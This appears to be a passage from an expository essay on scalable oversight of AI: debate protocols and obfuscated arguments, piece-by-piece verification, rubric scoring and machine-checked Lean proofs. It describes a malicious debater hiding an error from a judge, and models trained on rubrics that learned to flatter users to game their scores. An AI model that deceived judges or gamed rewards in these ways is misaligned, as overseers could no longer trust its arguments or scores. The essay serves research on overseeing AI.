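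The malicious debater can copy the honest debater's complaint and say that the proof of the test must also contain an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is wrong but can't say where. Almost every step the judge checks in either argument turns out to be correct.

The team did not think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding an error in a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds an error in the proof, that is some evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor is not evidence of anything.

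The team could not find such a difference between honest and obfuscated arguments in physics. Many honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are long and fail if any step is wrong. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but an honest one may not either, because a physicist may have to replace an intuition with a much longer argument that a layperson can follow. It is also hard to argue that the other side's argument is suspicious, because a physicist may sense from solving many problems that a certain approach will get messy, and this kind of knowledge doesn't divide into steps a judge can check.

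If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and nobody knows which, ten random checks will find it 1% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes 950 checks, nearly the whole argument. But if the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are false, ten random checks will find an error in a wrong argument at least 65% of the time, and 29 checks will do so about 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore enough for arguments that can survive many errors, but somebody has to know where to look when a single error can ruin the argument.

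### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, but they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find an error. They also assumed that the judge can read a description of a computation's state at any one moment. If the state is too large, the description is ambiguous, and the malicious debater can exploit the ambiguity, as in the iceberg debate. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the opponent for any single detail of a state, so the judge never has to read all of it. Barnes and colleagues found that this extends debate to NEXP, a larger class, if the debaters also know each other well enough to predict how the copies will answer.

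The obfuscated argument problem appears when the debaters' computing power is limited:

| Debate | Debaters' computing power | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | Unlimited | PSPACE: solving them takes a moderate amount of memory, but possibly exponential time |
| With cross-examination | Unlimited | NEXP: a solution may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check |
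| With or without cross-examination | Limited | MA: somebody can write out a complete argument of moderate length, which a fast randomized check can verify with a small chance of error |

The first two results gave hope that judges could rely on arguments far too long for anyone to write down. With limited debaters, judges can rely only on arguments that the debaters could go through in full. This could still be very useful, because a model can write and check much more than a person has time to read.

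But the argument may become much longer when the judge has to understand it. An expert can be justified in being 90% sure of many things without being able to prove them to a layperson in a reasonable time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI system can judge, but too long for the system even to write out in a form a person can judge. The hope behind following a single path was that the debaters could use the short form as a guide through the long one.

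### When nobody can choose the path

Following one path saves work only if someone knows which path to follow. No one knows this for an obfuscated argument, so the judges have to work through the whole tree, and factored evaluation saves no work compared with factored generation.

For this reason, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could fail to give the same result as the full tree. The paper outlines how developers might argue that a system trained through debate is safe.

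Iterated amplification has a similar weakness if the human, H, asks subquestions that the model, X, can't answer. Suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. H divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and asks X whether each range contains a factor. If X always answers "no", it will be right about 999 of them, and H will wrongly conclude that the number is prime. H would have to work through the whole tree of subquestions to tell it from one that reaches a correct conclusion.

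In amplification, however, nobody chooses a bad split on purpose, and H could get the right answer by using the fast test instead. In a debate, the malicious side looks for the split that makes its error hardest to find. But the honest debater warns the judge that the conclusion is wrong, while H may get no warning.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to require a complete argument from the start. In the basic protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step in enough detail for a person to check it. The other points to one step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find any error by going through all the steps, because the debaters can predict how a person would judge each one.

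Under the protocol, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The malicious debater in the RSA-2048 example could no longer just say that there is no factor below X, because it would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

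People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses probabilities. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of human raters would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other model disputes the estimate, raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

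Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that changing the probability of each human answer by at most *δ* changes the probability of the final result by less than *Kδ*, where *K* is a fixed number. The required number of human judgments grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, and it can be very large even when it doesn't depend on the length of the argument. For *K* = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step. Researchers rarely try to minimize such numbers in a proof, so far fewer samples might be enough in practice.

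The main limitation is that the entire argument must be short enough to write out. The protocol removes nearly all of the judge's work but none of the debaters'. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether another protocol could handle longer arguments while giving the honest side an efficient way to win.

### Estimating where the error might be

A complete argument for a large change to a computer program would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by returning to a single path, but without requiring the honest side to find the error.

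One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low. This subclaim becomes the next one to split, and the process continues until a person can judge a subclaim directly. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if the label is right, and loses points if it is wrong. The estimator's score is the reverse.

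Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person finds the subclaim true, the prover gains 0.1 points, and if false, it loses 0.9. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

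So the prover gains nothing from hiding the error, even though the estimator never found it. Under the full rules, the prover also earns a reward when its original answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate, and each round includes a check of whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with the previous ones.

Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover can pick any subclaim and say that 90% is too low, for a small but certain gain of 0.1 points. With three levels of ten subclaims each, the estimator can spread its doubt over 1,000 statements, so the honest prover gains only 0.001 points from any one of them. Such a small reward would have little effect on a model in training.

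### Arguments that survive a few errors

To make the reward larger, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the prover's argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing when each subanswer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. If the conclusion depends on 40 subclaims all being true, *ρ* is 40, because an estimator can deny the conclusion by giving each subclaim a 2.5% chance of being the false one. Ought's rule that every step of a claim tree must pass is unstable in this sense.

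An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies support a certain drug. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies do. To deny that this is a majority, the estimator has to count at least ten of the 40 as wrong, so the chance of error it assigns to each of the 40 must average at least 25%. The prover can identify a sound study among them and gain about 0.25 points by picking it, instead of 0.025. In this example, *ρ* is 4.

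Stability also determines how long training takes. With *d* levels of *q* subclaims, an honest side that picks subclaims at random needs about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to find a single hidden error. In the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With ten subclaims, five levels and a *ρ* of 4, *q*<sup>*d*</sup> is 100,000 and *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> is 1,024.

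If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol is still safe but less useful, because it rejects true and false conclusions alike. It therefore rules out many mathematical proofs, in which one false step ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with software and using debate for less exact claims. But a long chain of reasoning in physics may be just as fragile as a proof and much harder to write in a form that software can check, and the protocol would not help an honest debater who had no other argument.

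An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains a new definition. The corrected theorem still leaves practical problems unsolved. An honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim. The bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim at the same level, so each split has to be small, and 60 studies would need several levels. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, which nobody has.

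In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They instead design protocols for a judge and a single untrusted model. One group of protocols is for computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong. The judge checks a sample of the answers, and the model separately proves that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. If an error rate of up to 10% can't change the result, a small sample is enough, as in the example of 1,000 steps.

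Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, a judge with only one model has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result would not mean much if changing a few human answers could overturn it. Asking several people or rephrasing the question could make a result more robust.

So an argument has to tolerate some errors whether the judge relies on the estimator or on a random sample. When a fragile argument is written out in full, an opponent can help by finding the error and pointing to it.

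### Tests with language models

Some recent experiments support debate in general. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that on problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate helped more than consultancy if the judge was capable enough. This held for three pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5. In experiments with smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini debating before GPT-5-nano, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful improvement. Neither result shows how debate would fare against obfuscated arguments, because a judge's average accuracy can improve even if a debater trained to hide errors could still win.

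Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate by training two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models replaced the human judge in deciding whether the final subclaims were true. The training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that revealed nothing useful.

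Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, because the theory describes how ideal players behave but does not guarantee that training will produce them. This concern is reasonable, especially since the proof contains no usable method for finding a good estimator. But their experiment is weak evidence that training can't work. They trained for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so at most 20 times. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas in the original protocol it competes with the prover for points. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

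## Language models that check answers piece by piece

A developer can ask a language model whether an answer is right, either all at once or one piece at a time, instead of having an opponent look for errors in a debate. Researchers have often measured whether models judge answers better than they write them, usually with judges that read the whole answer. They have compared whole-answer judging with piece-by-piece judging much less often, and rarely with the same amount of computation for both.

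### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Because the two raw success rates aren't comparable, researchers usually have the model write several answers to each question and a judge select from them. The gap is then the accuracy of the selected answers minus the accuracy of a single answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express this as

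gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*),

where *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the judge, and *J* is the average quality of the answers. The judge can be the same model as the writer.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related measure, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right. That is 82%, a gain of 22 points. If another model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge accepts every answer, the judge is right 95% of the time but the gain is zero.

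A positive gap doesn't always show skill at judging. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) finds a positive gap on three sets of test questions by taking the most common answer, which requires no judge. Writing and checking many answers also takes more computation than writing one. A positive gap therefore shows that the selection is informative, but not that checking is the best use of the extra computation.

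### Knowing that an answer is bad and saying why

A judge may sense that an answer is wrong without being able to explain the problem to anyone else. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write short summaries about some aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to describe a flaw in words. They put these three abilities on the same scale:

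- Generation is the average quality of one answer.
- Discrimination is the quality of the answer the model prefers when it has written two.
- Critique is the quality of the answer that comes out better when the model criticizes both and a person judges how serious each criticism is.

The models did better at discrimination and critique than at generation, except on tasks they couldn't do at all. On summaries, they did worse at critique than at discrimination, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. They seemed able to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques. They also did worse at critique than at discrimination on a logic puzzle, but better on six-digit addition and a reading test.

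Saunders and colleagues give possible reasons for both results. Critique has an advantage because a person checks each one, so the model can offer a complaint that might be wrong. In discrimination, a model may detect a careless author's writing style and mark the summary down without finding any particular mistake. Factored evaluation can use only what an expert can put into words, so a model's discrimination may overstate how much the model could help a human judge.

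People who saw its critiques still found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who worked alone, although the summaries were short enough for anyone to check in about ten minutes.

### Where judging is no easier

Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per question, then kept the ones it rated highly. On trivia questions, the largest model in the Qwen-2 family answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. The researchers suggest that a fact is either stored in the model or not, so having the model check its own answers adds little.

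Sudoku should produce a large gap because a finished grid is easy to check in theory, but a given model may still be unable to carry out the check. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. A model with a tenth as many parameters solved 2% and gained nothing from filtering.

Models from 2024 seldom checked their work unprompted. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. The newer models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving the problem. If so, the small gain doesn't mean that checking is useless.

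The newer models improved the answers of models from other families. A model accepted another model's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike, so ensembling should work better with judges from different families.

Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on specialist knowledge. Gains were smaller for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) too, which they attribute to the lack of a quick check. A well-known quick check does exist, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results, but it helps only if the judge uses it.

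Results on facts vary more than Song and colleagues' trivia test suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the first answers much faster than the ability to recognize them.

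The gap also appears in commercial models when their training data contains little about a fact. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it judged a score that somebody else proposed, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. Guessing would average 50%, so 84% is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. The model was therefore better at judging scores than producing them, but by less than the difference between 84% and 50%.

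The two studies probably got different results because they tested different judgments. Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers, and a model that has just generated a wrong answer is likely to rate it as plausible. GPT 5.4 judged scores that came from elsewhere.

Davidson and colleagues also found a case in which models were worse at judging answers than at producing them. They changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but judged both the old and new answers correct when asked about each. The training data did not include any statement that the old answer was now wrong.

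*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) reports a similar unevenness in models that judged reasoning about medical statements. They were right 98–100% of the time on questions of cause and effect, but only 20–60% of the time, about as often as a coin flip, on "compositional grounding", in which several details have to fit together. This is a bad sign for dividing the work, because a judge that sees each piece separately can't see whether the details fit together.

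Getting better at solving problems does not reliably make a model better at judging solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to produce solutions became only slightly better at checking them, and sometimes worse. Training models to check solutions improved their checking a great deal, including on solutions by other models. *Guided Verifier* (2026) reports a similar separation between solving and checking for problems that involve images. Developers who want good judges probably have to train models to judge.

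### Scoring each step

Nearly all of these judges assessed complete answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) is the best-known comparison between scoring complete answers and scoring single steps. One model learned from whether a solution's final answer was right (outcome supervision). Another learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps (process supervision), and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. For each of 500 competition problems, each model picked the solution it scored highest from up to 1,860 candidates. The step-by-step model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

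Both models chose from the same solutions, and each could score a solution in one pass, so judging took similar computation. Their training differed, because the step labels took much more human work and the two models learned from different sets of solutions. Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched training data.

These results are stronger evidence for detailed feedback than for factored evaluation. The step-by-step model scored each step with access to the problem and all the earlier steps, so it never worked with limited context.

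Multiplying the scores also penalizes longer solutions, as did Ought's requirement that every step of a claim tree pass, so the judge may rank a short wrong solution above a long right one.

The problems have since become much harder. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 solutions by three leading models to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models, got more than half its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions entirely right.

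Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps. These are three of the results, averaged so that a judge who accepts every step or solution scores 50% in the first two columns:

| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | Location of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

The verdicts on whole solutions are derived from the verdicts on steps, so the table does not compare divided with undivided judging. It does show that even GPT-5 was better at recognizing that a proof was wrong than at finding its first error. Finding the error is harder because there are more ways to be mistaken, but an honest debater has to do it to point a judge to the faulty step.

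Weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. The two scores that Pandit and colleagues publish for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Splitting the solution into smaller steps won't help if the judge approves every step. This weakness had not shown up on older test problems. A Qwen model specialized for scoring steps scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an easier benchmark, but 37.3 on these proofs.

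Pandit and colleagues note that many step-scoring models estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is correct. A solution can contain a false statement and still reach the right answer by luck. They cite work in which using these scores as rewards improved training only slightly more than rewarding the final answer.

### Splitting a text into claims

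A judge can check a summary or report one statement at a time, even though it has no steps. Ought tried this in *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023). A model splits a summary into claims, checks each one against the source, and combines the results to decide whether the summary contains anything made up.

On HaluEval, a test of whether a summary contains invented material, the method was right 76.2% of the time, the best published result at that point, where guessing would be right half the time. George and Stuhlmüller then used the method to estimate how many invented claims models put into summaries of academic papers. The average was 0.84 per summary for GPT-4 and 1.55 for Claude 2. After the models saw critiques based on the individual claims and revised their summaries, the averages fell to 0.46 and 0.95. However, the same kind of check both produced the critiques and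 counted the remaining errors, so the averages before and after revision both leave out any errors that this kind of check misses.

Checking ten claims takes at least ten judgments, while a judge who reads the whole summary makes one. The HaluEval result therefore doesn't show whether splitting the summary would work better than judging the whole summary ten times and taking a vote.

Splitting an answer can itself introduce errors. Suppose a summary says a drug lowered blood pressure, but only in patients over 60. A model might split this into "the drug lowered blood pressure" and "the patients were over 60", and both could be false even though the original sentence is true. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined why some fact-checking studies reported that splitting helped and others that it hurt. It found that smaller claims are easier to check, but each split adds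 noise. Splitting a claim that is already simple helps little and can still remove context.

Checking each statement in a text separately can't reveal what the text leaves out, even if the text is split perfectly. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom with an active king as its main character, but didn't mention that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. A judge who checked each statement against the story might well approve them all. To notice the omission, someone has to read the story and ask what a good description would contain.

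### Scoring against a list

One way to catch omissions is to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, does this for medical questions. 262 physicians helped write its 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations. One criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for recommending a dangerous dose. A model judges each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

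The physicians did the hardest part of the division by deciding what mattered in each conversation, so the judge only has to answer a series of narrow questions. HealthBench measures how good the replies are, but it does not test whether using a list works better than asking a judge for an overall score.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test by using lists of criteria, or rubrics, to train a model. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the best version scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings without a rubric. But in that version the judge gave a single score based on the whole list, rather than separate verdicts to be added up.

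This suggests that the content of the list helped more than dividing the judgment. A rubric lists what experts consider important, which a judge without one has to work out. Giving the judge an expert's reference answer worked about as well as giving it a rubric. Both methods gave the judge more information, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the same information is more useful in pieces.

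A model trained on a list of criteria also learns to exploit what the list omits. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), models learned to open with compliments to the user or to praise their own answers, which raised their scores without improving the content. The researchers noticed the gap only after a model had exploited it, and then added criteria against these habits. Leike and colleagues had foreseen the problem of aspects of an answer that go unassessed in 2018.

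Using a judge to select the best of many answers is less risky than training a model on the judge's scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates that if a judge's scores correlate with true quality at *ρ*, choosing the highest-scoring answer gives a fraction *ρ* of the improvement a perfect judge would give. In its simulation with 4,096 answers, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gave 50.2% of that improvement. But the calculation assumes that the relationship between score and quality also holds for the highest-scoring answers. Training changes which answers the model writes, and the paper cites experiments in which the score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

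### Critiques of critiques

Critiques can be misleading, but other models can criticize them in turn. Suppose one model's critique is that the description of the story should mention Minecraft. A second model's critique might be that the story never mentions a video game, and a third model could quote the story's last line, which names "Minecraft Steve". A judge who has not read the story can then use the quote to settle the disagreement.

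*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. It reports encouraging evidence from tests with people and with models. The proposal is likely to hold when each reply narrows the dispute. If the replies introduce new considerations instead, the last critique may be as hard to judge as the original answer. For example, Saunders and colleagues note that how to solve climate change may depend on complicated economics, and the economic questions may depend in turn on predictions about the climate.

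They also ran one of the few comparisons that keep computation roughly equal. A model wrote several critiques of its own summary, chose the one it rated most helpful, and used it to revise the summary. This revision was better than one made without a critique. But writing several new summaries and choosing the best worked about as well, and writing several revisions without critiques and choosing the best seemed to work better than either.

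So when the aim was a better summary, the computation used to judge critiques could have produced more summaries instead. A critique may still be worth the computation for a person who has to decide whether to trust the summary. But Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a bad one.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, the checking can be divided completely. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in exact notation. A small program then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or results already proved. This check doesn't require understanding the theorem or the overall strategy of the proof.

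The program makes practically no mistakes, so it can require every one of a million steps to pass and still accept correct proofs. Human judges applying the same rule would reject correct proofs by mistake. Obfuscated arguments also fail, because whoever makes the claim has to write out the entire proof and the program rejects false steps.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research problems and noted that they were hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems with a Lean proof for each. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that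 none of the proofs contained "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

Translating a proof takes considerable work because the translation has to include steps that a mathematician would skip as obvious. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalize and verify it. By these figures, checking took about a fifth as long as finding, even with the translation included.

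OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts from it on October 6. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and that the average result took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. People had to check the rest by reading them.

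Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

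Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. This would help readers decide how far to trust the unformalized proofs, since a reader's approval is weaker evidence that a proof is correct if the model writes many wrong proofs for each correct one.

A proof that passes in Lean can still prove the wrong statement. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A reader might take a theorem stating that *a* − *b* = 0 to mean that *a* and *b* are equal, but in Lean it means only that *a* is not larger than *b*. Lean will correctly accept a valid proof of the theorem even if the reader misunderstands what it states. A person who understands the subject therefore has to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what the author claims, which takes far less reading than checking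 the whole proof.

They also have to compare the formal proof with the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the paper it came with. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to understand the solution may therefore be reading an argument that no machine has checked.

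Lean also doesn't determine whether a result is new, important or useful to other mathematicians. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. These judgments depend on how a paper relates to the rest of mathematics, which a program that checks one inference at a time doesn't evaluate.

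In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The proof has 1,147 pages, and OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. A complete translation into Lean would let a machine check every inference, but the physicists would still have to decide whether the formal definition of "exists" is the one they meant.
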